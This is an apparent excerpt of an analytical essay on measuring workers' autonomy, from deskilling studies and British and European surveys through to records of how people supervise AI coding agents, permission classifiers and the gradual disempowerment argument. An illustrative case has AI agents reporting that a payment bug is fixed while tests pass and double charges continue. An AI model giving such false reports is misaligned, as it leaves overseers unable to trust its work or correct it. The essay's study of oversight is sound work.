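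Workers in the same surveys also estimated how long an average person would need to learn their job. The median estimate stayed between six and eight months from 1976 to 1985, and about a quarter of jobs took less than a month to learn. Employers may have been asking for more schooling for jobs that were no harder to learn. Handel also warns that some workers may have answered the education question with their own education in mind. The upgrading in these surveys is probably real but smaller than the schooling figures suggest.

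Computers do not seem to have reversed the trend in West Germany. Spitz's *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands* found that tasks within occupations had become more complex since 1979, most of all in the occupations that computerised fastest.

In *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, Vallas (1988) combined official statistics with survey data and found that jobs in the American communications industry became more skilled between 1950 and 1980, after which a deskilling trend began. Jobs in more automated workplaces offered less autonomy and required less thought.

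*Work & Technology in Telephone*, a New York Telephone worker's account in Dissent, dates the change earlier. It describes how workers began a strike in 1971 that lasted more than seven months, into 1972, confident of their skill and initiative. Over the next decade they lost much of both, partly because the company reorganised the work. The industry's figures were still rising for most of that decade. Both accounts can be true, since an industry can add skilled jobs while its existing craft workers lose skill. But anyone relying on the industry-wide figures would have learned of the craft workers' loss years late.

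Fraser's Australian study found neither upgrading nor deskilling between 2001 and 2008. It used a national survey of 7,000 to 8,000 employed people a year. One scale combined three questions about autonomy, and another combined three about skill-intensity, Fraser's term for how far a job uses and extends the skills a worker already has. Both averages fell in the first half of the period and returned to about their starting level by 2008. Some of the initial drop may be because people answer differently the first time they see a question. The survey's core questions did not properly cover substantive complexity, so Fraser could not test whether it rose while autonomy stayed the same.

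### Why case studies and economy-wide studies disagree

Spenner noticed that research on the whole economy found little net change in skill, while case studies found large changes in both directions. Averaging partly explains the difference. If half of all jobs gain ten points of skill and the other half lose ten, the average stays the same, but a case study of any one of those jobs would find a large change. A case study can show how a telephone company took decisions away from its technicians, but it can't show how many other companies did the same.

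The two camps also disagreed about what they were measuring. According to Fraser, the writers who saw deskilling mostly meant that workers had lost control, while those who saw upgrading meant that jobs required more knowledge. Both were right if jobs became more complex while workers lost autonomy. Fraser says the debate ended around 1990 because of exhaustion and the failure to agree on a definition.

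Another problem was the ratings used in many economy-wide studies. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government reference work, scored each occupation for complexity, and researchers multiplied each score by the number of people in the occupation. But as Handel explains, the government mostly did not rate the jobs again, so these studies could detect people moving between occupations but not changes within one. If every typist in the country had lost all say over her work, the typists' score would have stayed the same. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) notes that broad occupational categories also reveal little about the work inside them, although they clearly show blue-collar jobs shrinking from 40% of the American labour force in 1950 to about 25% in 1996.

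Case studies have a matching weakness. DiPrete (1988), in *The upgrading and downgrading of occupations*, objects that they tend to overlook how varied the jobs in one occupation are, and that the boundary between neighbouring occupations can move. Suppose a bakery gives its two most experienced bakers the title of production manager, but nobody's work changes. The remaining bakers are now less skilled on average, so a researcher who studied only people called bakers would report deskilling.

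### How an average can rise while jobs lose control

Even when someone rates every job again each year, the average discretion score can rise while some workers lose discretion. Suppose an accurate survey scores discretion from 0 to 100 at a company with sixty craft workers and forty professionals. The company then gives the craft workers less say and moves most of its workforce into professional jobs.

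| | Craft workers | Professionals | Average discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 people, score 80 | 40 people, score 90 | 84 |
| After | 20 people, score 70 | 80 people, score 90 | 86 |

The average rises by two points, though no job gained any control and one kind of job lost some. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, use a formula that separates the two effects:

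change in average = Σ W₀ΔA + Σ A₀ΔW + Σ ΔA ΔW

W₀ is an occupation's share of the workforce at the start, A₀ is its discretion score at the start, and Δ marks the change in each. The first sum is the change within occupations. Craft workers made up 60% of the workforce and their score fell by 10, which gives −6. The second sum is the effect of people moving between occupations, using the starting scores. Forty per cent of the workforce moved from jobs scoring 80 to jobs scoring 90, which gives +4. The last sum is also +4. It corrects the first sum, which applied the fall in craft workers' score even to the craft jobs that had disappeared.

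Weighting the fall instead by the later workforce, in which only 20% are craft workers, would make the change within occupations −2. The choice of weights affects the size of the change but not its sign, which a company would most need to know.

The two rows don't show what happened to individual workers. If the company retrained forty of its craft workers as professionals, each of them gained ten points, and only the twenty who stayed in craft work lost any. If it dismissed forty craft workers and hired forty professionals from outside, the people who lost the most are not in the second row, so an average over those who remain leaves them out, as it did the partners who lost their vote. The rows also don't show whether anyone at the company can still change what it makes.

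Freeman and colleagues applied the formula to 371 American occupations between 2005 and 2015, using a government database in which workers describe their own jobs. The share of workers reporting a high degree of freedom to make decisions fell from 71.5% to 66.8%. Changes within occupations lowered the share by 4.5 points, while movement between occupations raised it by half a point. That movement was too small to hide the loss, unlike in the invented company. But a researcher who applied the 2005 ratings to the 2015 workforce would have reported a half-point rise in freedom instead of a fall of nearly five points.

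That mistake is easy to make because the database covers about 900 occupations and updates roughly 100 of them a year, so a complete round takes about nine years. Freeman and colleagues also found that changes within occupations outweighed movement between them for 222 of the 244 questions they examined. They do not establish what caused the fall in freedom, and a meta-analysis covering a longer period found a rise instead. *Placing job characteristics in context* found that workers had on average reported more autonomy and more varied skills since 1975.

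Fraser's panel shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Between 2001 and 2008, the occupations that used people's skills most fully grew from 34.8% to 37.4% of the sample, and those that used them least shrank slightly. This shift should have raised average skill use a little, but the average did not rise. Some jobs may have come to use people's skills less, though the changes are too small to be sure.

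### Which records showed the change in time

People who lived through the nineteenth-century change noticed it. In 1888 the anarchist writer Peter Kropotkin described workers becoming "mere servants to some machine", in a passage that Atack and colleagues quote. Like the telephone worker's account, this was early and correct about the direction of change for the workers it described, but it couldn't show how many others were in the same position.

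Official statistics could have supplied the number, but they used the wrong categories. A government classification of 1897 counted both craft workers and machine operatives as "skilled", so the total stayed the same when a factory replaced a shoemaker with a machine hand. Alba Edwards, who worked on the census, separated the two groups in a 1917 article. Using categories like these, researchers reported in 2014 that the skilled craft share of American manufacturing jobs had fallen by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910.

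Evidence on deskilling took even longer to emerge from the Hand and Machine Labor study. The job titles were in print in 1899, but the department had set out to measure production times, and Atack and colleagues did not estimate how much of the deskilling came from machinery until 2023. There was a similar but smaller delay with Handel's surveys. The answers existed from 1969 onwards, but sociologists who complained that no such data existed mostly overlooked them.

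The 1890s agents also arrived too late to see most of the hand work. For about three-quarters of the products, they found no suitable workshop still using hand methods and had to track down employers and workers who remembered them. One of the methods they recorded dated from 1813. They left out bicycles because nobody had ever made them by hand, so there was nothing to compare the factory with. A company that wants to know later what its staff could do without AI agents would have to record it beforehand or depend on the memories of people who may have left.

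Annual surveys are also slow to show a trend. Fraser's scales could detect a change in the average over four or five years, but the British surveys had to run for twenty years before a lasting trend could be told apart from ordinary fluctuation. A firm whose last experienced staff retire in ten years would lose them before it had that much evidence.

The narrowing of each person's work might have given an earlier signal. A factory owner in 1880 could have used the payroll and a list of operations to work out how much of a shoe the average employee made. In the survey's hand workshop, one shoemaker made the whole shoe, and across all the products, the average worker performed a far smaller share of the operations in factories than in hand workshops. An office could make the same calculation today by counting how many steps of a process each employee still performs. It would also need to count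 the people who understand the whole process, because a firm with highly specialised staff can remain firmly under the control of a manager who does.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nineteenth-century machines took over cutting, sewing and stitching, but not planning. "Overseeing" was among the most common activities on the list of those that could not then be mechanised. Atack and colleagues note that such tasks, which depended on human judgement, remained impossible to automate until the recent arrival of AI. Even the numerically controlled machine tools that Noble studied ran on programs that people wrote in an office.

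When craft workers lost control, it usually passed to a foreman, an engineer or an owner. History therefore has hardly any examples of people as a whole losing control, so we can't learn from it how the usual statistics would change if that happened.

Average skill levels in a table of occupations like Adler's might well rise as work passes to AI agents. Agents can take on planning as well as execution, and a firm that uses them for both may keep mainly the staff who supervise, who would tend to have degrees and professional titles. If a bakery dismissed its twelve bakers and kept two production planners, who approve whatever schedule the agent proposes, the change would appear in the table as upgrading.

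## What surveys of workplace autonomy record

In a table of occupations, the two production planners who approve an agent's schedule would count as upgraded, but an interviewer could ask them how much say they have over their own tasks, known as task discretion. Researchers on Britain's Skills and Employment Survey have interviewed workers about their jobs since 1986, and their figures on task discretion go back to 1992.

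### Four questions and a threshold

Interviewers ask employees how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. The possible answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not much at all". In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues score the answers from 4 down to 1, average the four scores and round the result. They classify employees whose rounded score is 4 as having "high discretion".

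An average of 3.5 rounds up to 4, so someone who answers "a great deal" twice and "a fair amount" twice counts as having high discretion. So does someone who answers "a great deal" three times but "not much" when asked about their say over which tasks to do. WISERD's *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, a summary by the survey's lead researcher, describes the whole group as having "a great deal of influence", which slightly overstates some of their answers.

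The share of employees with high discretion fell from 62% in 1992 to 44% in 2012 and 34% in 2024. Duncan Gallie, writing for the British workplace organisation IPA, identifies two periods of decline, from 1992 to 2001 and from 2012 to 2024, with little change in between.

The threshold makes the decline look steeper than the average does. *Job Control in Britain*, by Inanc, Felstead and colleagues, scored the same answers from 0 to 3 and found that the average fell from 2.44 in 1992 to 2.19 in 2012. The average would fall by the same amount if every employee lowered one of the four answers by one step. In a firm where everyone started with two answers of "a great deal" and two of "a fair amount", that change would cut the share with high discretion from 100% to zero. The decline is real, but the average in 2012 was still above 2, the score for "a fair amount" of influence.

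The average fell in all nine occupational groups that Inanc and colleagues compared, from 2.72 to 2.52 among managers and from 2.16 to 1.75 among machine operatives. Movement between occupations therefore does not explain the decline.

### Who answered

For the 2024 round, interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses to find people aged 20 to 65 who had done at least an hour of paid work in the past week. They identified 8,799 and interviewed 2,824 (32%), according to the technical report by Butt, Moss and colleagues (2025), *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*. The 2017 rate was 50%, but interviewers then chose one person per address instead of up to two. In 2024 they interviewed somebody in 40% of eligible households, so cooperation fell less than the two rates suggest.

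However, the 32% leaves out addresses where interviewers never found out who lived there, which were 38% of the addresses they should have checked. If these addresses had as many workers on average as the others, only about 20% of eligible people took part.

Low response rates are a general problem for British surveys. The official Labour Force Survey had a response rate of only 16.7% in early 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex A*. The researchers weighted the answers to match the working population by age, sex, education, occupation and region, among other things, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. If people on unpredictable shifts were harder to find at home and also had less say over their work, the survey would overstate how much discretion workers have.

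Falling response rates probably do not explain much of the trend. About half of those selected took part in 2012, and about half in 2017, yet discretion still fell between those years. According to Gallie, it kept falling at almost the same pace after 2017.

Whether people answer online or to an interviewer also affects the results. In 2024 the researchers gave the same questionnaire to a separate sample, almost all of whom completed it online. Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025), in a companion report also titled *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, found that on 81% of the questions most likely to attract flattering answers, the online sample answered less positively than people who spoke to an interviewer. If a future round moved online, the researchers might therefore record a fall in discretion even if nothing at work had changed.

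### Meetings without influence

A worker with little say over her own tasks might still help decide how the organisation runs. In 2024, 74% of employees said management held meetings where they could express their views about what was happening in the organisation, but 28% said they had a great deal or quite a lot of say in decisions that affected how they did their jobs.

Meetings and employees' influence moved in opposite directions from 2012 to 2017 and again from 2017 to 2024, so anyone who used meetings to track influence would have got the direction wrong both times. *Participation at Work in Britain*, the report by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues on the previous survey round, shows that meetings became less common between 2012 and 2017, while the share of employees with influence rose from 26% to 30%. Meetings then became more common, rising from 65% to 74% by 2024, while influence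 fell.

The 2024 report seems to rank its influence figure in two ways, as "lower even than that of 1992" in the headline and as the second lowest on record in the body. The data support both. Influence was lowest in 2012, at 26%, or 27% in the report published at the time. The 1992 figure was close to the 30% recorded in 2017. The exact figure for 2024, which Gallie gives as 27.6%, is between the 2012 and 1992 figures.

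These gaps are small. With about 2,500 employees in each round, chance could produce a difference of about 2.5 percentage points between rounds, roughly the size of the fall since 2017. Influence over the organisation has fluctuated, peaking at 37% in 2001, and is now near the bottom of its range. Task discretion has fallen by 28 points since 1992, far more than chance could explain.

Teams do not seem to have gained the influence that individual employees lost. The share of employees in teams with a significant say over their work fell from 22% in 2017 to 15% in 2024. Managers also reported less influence over organisational decisions than before. This influence may have gone to senior executives, head offices, regulators or software, but the researchers did not ask who had gained it.

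### More skill and less say

Over the same period, British jobs came to require more qualifications. Davies, Felstead and colleagues report in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?* that 46% of workers in 2024 said they would need a graduate-level qualification to get their current job, up from 20% in 1986. In 2024, 9% said they lacked opportunities to use their knowledge and skills, half the share in 2001. Training also became much more common after 2017.

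Qualifications may overstate how much harder the jobs became, because the share of workers who say their job takes more than six months to learn to do well has stayed at about half since 1997. Even on this more cautious reading, skill requirements held steady while discretion fell, so Spenner's two dimensions of skill have diverged again. An employer who judged how much say staff had by their qualifications or training records would have missed the loss of discretion.

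### How a combined index can rise as influence falls

Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, based its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. One of the survey's seven measures of job quality is a "skills and discretion" index, which has risen since 2010.

Some components of the index have risen and others have fallen. According to Eurofound's *Trends in job quality*, workers had more opportunities to use and develop their skills and better access to training. But employers consulted them less, involved them less in improving how the work was organised, and gave them less opportunity to apply their own ideas. These declines affected both men and women.

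An invented index with four equally weighted parts, each scored from 0 to 100, shows how this can happen.

| Part of the index | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of skills | 50 | 60 |
| Training | 40 | 54 |
| Applying one's own ideas | 60 | 54 |
| Consultation | 50 | 44 |
| Average | 50 | 53 |

The index rises by three points, although both measures of influence fall by six. If the influence measures counted double, the index would stay the same, and if they counted triple, it would fall. The choice of weights therefore determines whether jobs appear to have improved. For example, a bakery chain's index could rise for years if the chain sent its bakers on more courses while ignoring their suggestions.

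An average across occupations can hide a loss of control in the same way, but a combined index can hide one even for a single worker whose job title never changes. Eurofound already collects the answers to each question, so a researcher interested in control could simply report them separately and use the combined index only for overall job quality.

Eurofound reports that the share of employees who could adapt their own hours within limits rose from 16% in 2010 to 22% in 2024. The typical European employee may have gained some say over when to work while losing some say over how their employer organises the work.

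### When software gives the orders

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as allocating tasks, setting hours or monitoring performance. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that in the 2024 European survey, 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks, and 10% said one determined their working hours.

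Estimates depend heavily on the question asked. In AIM-WORK, a separate survey by the European Commission's researchers, 24% of EU workers had their working time allocated automatically through digital devices (Social Europe, *The Algorithmic Workplace*), more than twice Eurofound's 10%. One possible reason is that a worker who receives her shifts through an app might say that a device allocates them, even if a manager wrote the rota. Employers' answers differ again, with a quarter of workplaces automating decisions that managers traditionally made, according to a study for the Commission cited in Desmarais's *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*.

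Most recent studies link algorithmic management to less autonomy, but the link depends on what the software does. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the AIM-WORK survey to compare workers across all 27 EU countries. Overall, those under algorithmic management had less autonomy, were less able to take breaks and felt more stress. The link to less autonomy was strongest when software directed how people carried out tasks and how fast. The associations varied in size between practices, and some kinds of software went with better conditions on some measures.

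Eurofound's results are also mixed. Employees under algorithmic management faced heavier demands, especially in the pace and amount of their work, but their resources for coping with those demands, such as autonomy and support, showed no uniform pattern. Automated task allocation had the weakest link with job strain. Automated scheduling was associated with more strain overall, but it seemed to soften the effects slightly for employees in already strained jobs.

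National institutions may also matter. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) examined digital monitoring and algorithmic management together. It found harmful associations almost entirely in central and eastern EU countries and generally neutral results in western ones, a difference it attributed to labour market institutions. If this is right, software alone does not determine how much say workers keep, and Noble concluded the same about machine tools.

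Some groups of workers fare much worse. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, 43% of the online platform workers surveyed were both closely monitored and restricted in their choice of tasks. For *Computer in command* (2024), the Foundation for European Progressive Studies surveyed over 6,000 Nordic union members. Those under algorithmic management in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing reported less autonomy. Neither group represents the whole workforce.

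These studies compare different people at one time, so they cannot show that software caused the loss. Employers may install scheduling software mainly in jobs that already offered little discretion, because routine work is easier to schedule. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the same workers before and after their employers introduced the software, along with similar workers whose employers did not.

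### Why AI does not explain the British decline

Britain lost 28 points between 1992 and 2024, 18 of them by 2012, ten years before the release of ChatGPT. The later decline also began before generative AI was in use. Interviews for the latest round ended in July 2024, before many people worked with AI agents.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that the share of workers using AI software rose from 15% in the third quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second quarter of 2024. The survey question did not define AI, so part of the rise could reflect workers learning to apply the term to software they already had.

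The groups that used AI most were generally not the ones that lost the most discretion. Men used AI more than women, and nearly half of the best-paid tenth of workers used it, but discretion fell more among women, and particularly sharply in caring and sales jobs. Skill level is a partial exception, because highly skilled workers lost about as much discretion after 2017 as the least skilled. Still, if AI had been the main cause, the losses would probably have followed its use more closely.

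Older software could have played some part. A researcher Desmarais interviewed dates algorithmic management to the 1990s, when the first decline began. Brexit and the pandemic also disrupted British workplaces between 2017 and 2024.

AI may equally have given some users more discretion, with other changes outweighing this in the average. The 2024 round recorded both AI use and discretion, but simply comparing AI users with non-users would mislead, because people in well-paid jobs had more discretion before they had AI. Each round also interviews different people, so AI users' 2024 answers cannot be compared with their own answers from 2017.

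### The engineer with ten agents

An engineer at an online shop directs ten AI agents that maintain its payment system. After one of their updates, the system starts charging some customers twice. She tells the agents to fix it. They report that they have, and the tests pass, but the double charges continue. She can't follow the code well enough to find the fault, and nobody else at the company has read it. The last working version is incompatible with the bank's new software, so she can't go back to it either.

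She can still truthfully give the top answer to all four British questions.

| She has a great deal of influence over | Why | What she still cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How hard she works | She decides how many agents to run and when to stop for the day | Stop the double charges by working harder |
| Which tasks she does | She chooses which problems to give the agents | Get this problem solved |
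| How she does them | She writes the instructions and picks the agent | Tell whether the agents' method is sound |
| The quality standards | She decides which tests the code must pass | Write a test that detects the fault |

Her score is 4, the highest possible. A colleague maintains an older system by hand. The company assigns his tasks and another team sets the standards, so he answers "a fair amount" twice and "not much" twice, for an average of 2.5. When his system charges a customer twice, he finds the fault in an afternoon and corrects it. She scores higher on the index, although he has more control over the payments.

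Her answers are accurate for measuring job quality, which is the purpose of the questions. Gallie and colleagues found that 64% of employees with high discretion were completely or very satisfied with their jobs, compared with 46% of the rest. The engineer may well enjoy hers. She might also report having a lot of say in decisions about how she does her job, so the question on organisational influence would not reveal the problem either.

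The question about how she does her tasks has also become ambiguous. She has a great deal of influence if she takes her task to be directing agents, but not much if she takes it to be writing payment software, because the agents choose the methods. Even if she answers "not much", her average is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. If engineers gradually switched from one interpretation to the other, researchers would record a change in discretion even though only the interpretation had changed.

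### People who leave, and people who get used to it

The British sample includes only people who have worked in the past week, so average discretion can rise when people with little discretion lose their jobs. If they find other work, their answers describe the new job.

Interviewers partly address this by asking respondents whether the number of people in their line of work has been cut in the past five years. In 2024, 29% said it had, down from 41% in 2012. But interviewers only question people who are still working, so they may miss cases where a company has closed a whole department.

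A better solution would cost relatively little. In 2024, interviewers reached 6,746 households with nobody eligible for the survey. They could have asked anyone there who had worked in the past five years why their job ended, how much say they had in it, and who or what does the work now.

Lowered expectations are harder to detect, because the answer "a great deal" has no fixed meaning. An engineer who has only worked with agents may feel that choosing the agents' instructions gives her a great deal of influence, while one who used to write the code herself may not. As engineers who used to write code retire, average reported discretion could rise without any change in the jobs.

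Reported discretion can also fall because workers come to expect more of it. In Britain, the average score fell by 0.27 between 1992 and 2001 both among employees with at least A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, and among those without. Growth in the number of educated workers, who may want more say, therefore cannot account for the decline, although expectations could have risen in both groups.

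Survey designers can check for shifting standards with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. An interviewer could describe a woman who approves the weekly rota an agent writes but cannot change the rules behind it, then ask how much influence she has over the rota. If respondents rated the same description higher in each round, their standards for influence would have fallen.

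The British survey has no permanent funding, and its last two rounds were seven years apart. Since AI use rose by nine points during the fieldwork for a single round, rounds this far apart are likely to miss much of the change.

### Questions that would do better

One question in the European survey suggests a better approach than asking about general influence, because it concerns whether a specific procedure exists. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 26% of workers said a computer program decided some elements of their work. Only 15% of all workers, or just over half of that group, also said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with its decisions.

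A procedure can exist without changing anything, just as a consultative meeting can. Interviewers could therefore ask what happened the last time somebody used it. Four questions would cover much of what the British index omits:

- The last time an AI system did something wrong in your work, did anyone correct the result, and how long did it take?
- If you wanted a different result, who could change it: you, a colleague, your manager, an outside supplier or nobody?
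- If the system were unavailable for a month, how much of its work could your team do?
- Have you ever formally challenged one of its decisions, and did the decision change?

The engineer would report that the double charges continued, that she knew of nobody who could stop them, and that her team could do little of the work without the agents. Her colleague would give better answers to all three questions, despite his lower score for discretion. Answers to the second question would also show who, if anyone, still had control, which the British figures do not.

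These questions should not be combined into one index, for the same reason that Eurofound's components are more useful separately. Interviewing several people from each workplace would also help. If the engineer says her manager could correct the payment system and the manager says the engineer could, both would appear to work somewhere with adequate oversight, and only comparing their answers would show that neither can do it.

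Surveys should offer "don't know" as a visible option. In the British survey, respondents could give that answer, but neither the interviewers nor the online form offered it at first. Butt, Jessop and colleagues found that it was most common for questions about the employer or organisation, which suggests that people know more about their own role than about the organisation around it. If many people at a company don't know who could change an AI system's decisions, that is worth recording, although survey researchers usually treat "don't know" answers as missing data.

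People can also be wrong about what they could do. Before the double charges began, the engineer might have confidently said she could correct any mistake her agents made. Asking about past events is more reliable than asking about hypothetical ones, but it doesn't help if nothing has gone wrong yet. If someone has never had to reverse an agent's work, "I have never tried" is a more useful answer than a guess.

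## What records of AI agent use reveal

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they understand the question, but AI agents leave a record as they work. The company running an agent can usually look up which commands it ran, whether anyone approved them and when somebody stopped it. These records accumulate daily, so they could show a change years before the next round of a survey like Britain's.

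### Counting what AI does

Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the gradual disempowerment argument, proposed several economic indicators for tracking disempowerment. These include the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the scale of AI spending that nobody supervises. Both are adoption measures, which track how much work or how many decisions AI handles.

Decisions made by agents and spending without human supervision are both hard to count. If an agent recommends buying a warehouse and the directors approve after two minutes' discussion, the company could record the decision as theirs or the agent's, and would presumably choose whichever looked better. Spending seems easier to measure because payment records show who authorised each purchase, but a supermarket whose software has reordered milk for twenty years would report a lot of unsupervised spending that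 worries no one.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that adoption measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost any power. The post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and mostly picks from what it offers. If each makes a hundred pictures with AI, they score the same on an adoption measure.

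Two businesses can have the same unsupervised spending but different degrees of human control. Suppose two bakeries each let an agent spend €20,000 a month on ingredients without asking. In one, the owner sets the limit, knows the suppliers and could place the orders herself tomorrow. In the other, nobody knows what the agent buys or how to change its orders.

Low adoption figures are still useful. If agents make none of a firm's purchases, the firm can't have lost control of its purchasing by delegating it to them. A high figure shows only where control might have been lost, and the post suggests then interviewing the people who use AI in that way.

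Some measures also separate kinds of use. Anthropic's economic research distinguishes automation, in which a person hands a task to its AI model Claude, from augmentation, in which they work on it together. In November 2025 augmentation was again more common on the company's chat service, after automation had overtaken it in the previous report. In a later Stanford study, reported by Webull, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude. These figures are more informative than a count of users, but they describe only how people divide the work. They don't show whether people could easily take back the tasks they hand over, or whether they understand the ones they collaborate on.

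### How long agents work alone

The most detailed public study of people supervising agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used two sources. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. They could see what kind of action each call was but could not link the calls into sessions. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

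Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that the fall came partly from people returning from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work, and partly from a larger and more varied group of users, since the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February.

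Running time is a poor measure of delegation, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that divides the job among several others finishes sooner still. A company could therefore hand over more work each month while its agents' turns got shorter.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already work more independently than people let them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar idea. All three companies sell AI and benefit if customers trust it with more work.

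Inside Anthropic, the average number of times people intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is what one would expect if the agent had improved. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may miss the same faults when grading work as when doing it.

### Whether experienced users are still watching

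Claude Code then asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step before the agent takes it, so they have little reason to interrupt. With experience, they let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the rise in automatic approval is no more alarming than ordinary delegation.

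The reasons people gave for interrupting partly support this. In an analysis of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing context or correcting the agent, 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% to users wanting to change the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns.

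The same figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely they supervise the agent. The default settings also push new users towards approving each step, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit them.

The number of interruptions per turn could also be misleading. If a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average three, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns stops the agent once every 20 minutes of its work, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% stops it once every 33. The experienced user would interrupt a larger share of turns but leave the agent alone for longer. The Decoder summarizes the findings less enthusiastically than Anthropic does, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much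 more often".

The experienced users may also be unusual. The analysis covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. People that keen may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning, in which case the figures reflect which users stayed rather than a change in how individuals used the agent.

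Experienced users probably don't simply stop paying attention, on this evidence. But the study can't show whether they notice the errors that matter, because it counted interruptions and not the times someone should have interrupted and didn't. Anthropic also notes that programmers can test an agent's output before releasing it. Watching and stepping in may work less well in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

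On the public API, people were involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls seemed to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. The involvement figures are upper limits on what the records show, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But some customers may have had people review the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

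The 0.8% figure is less reassuring than it looks because researchers who see each call separately can't detect a loss of control that builds up over thousands of reversible steps. The gradual disempowerment argument predicts this kind of loss. The engineer with ten agents, for example, could have undone any one of their edits when they made it, but by the time customers were paying twice, she could no longer go back to a version that worked.

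Supervision also depends partly on the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions let users direct the work at moments when they might not have stepped in themselves. But if a new version of the model asked fewer questions, users would have fewer of these chances without having chosen to give them up, so a record of interruptions should count the agent's questions separately.

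### When the default changes

Newer figures cast doubt on how effective approval was as supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

A 97% approval rate for permission requests could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people clicked without reading, and Anthropic thinks both are true. People reject two plans in five, which suggests that they save their attention for conception, in Braverman's sense, and approve execution with less scrutiny. An overall approval rate would hide this difference, because someone who sees one plan and fifty permission requests per session, and responds at these rates, approves 96% of the plans and requests combined.

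By summer 2026, many users had already stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen a different setting. In this mode, a separate automated check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Later figures on automatic approval therefore can't be compared directly with those from February, because a rise after August could mean either that users trusted the agent more or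 that they never opened the settings.

Less human approval may have made users safer. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode included at least one serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who chose auto mode before it was the default may have been doing different work. Anthropic was also justifying a product decision. But if the difference is real, an indicator that counted every lost approval as lost control would have recorded a safety improvement as a problem.

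The classifier changes what users depend on. Before August, a user who had stopped paying attention could start again by reading the next request. In auto mode she can still switch back or stop the agent, but whether a dangerous command reaches her depends on the classifier, which Anthropic designs and updates. Her guaranteed value now depends partly on how quickly she notices that the classifier has failed.

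### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents, and in September 2026 Anthropic proposed that they report regularly on this use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic measures the share of research using a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks involved in developing AI models and rated how far current AI automates each of them.

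| Level | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
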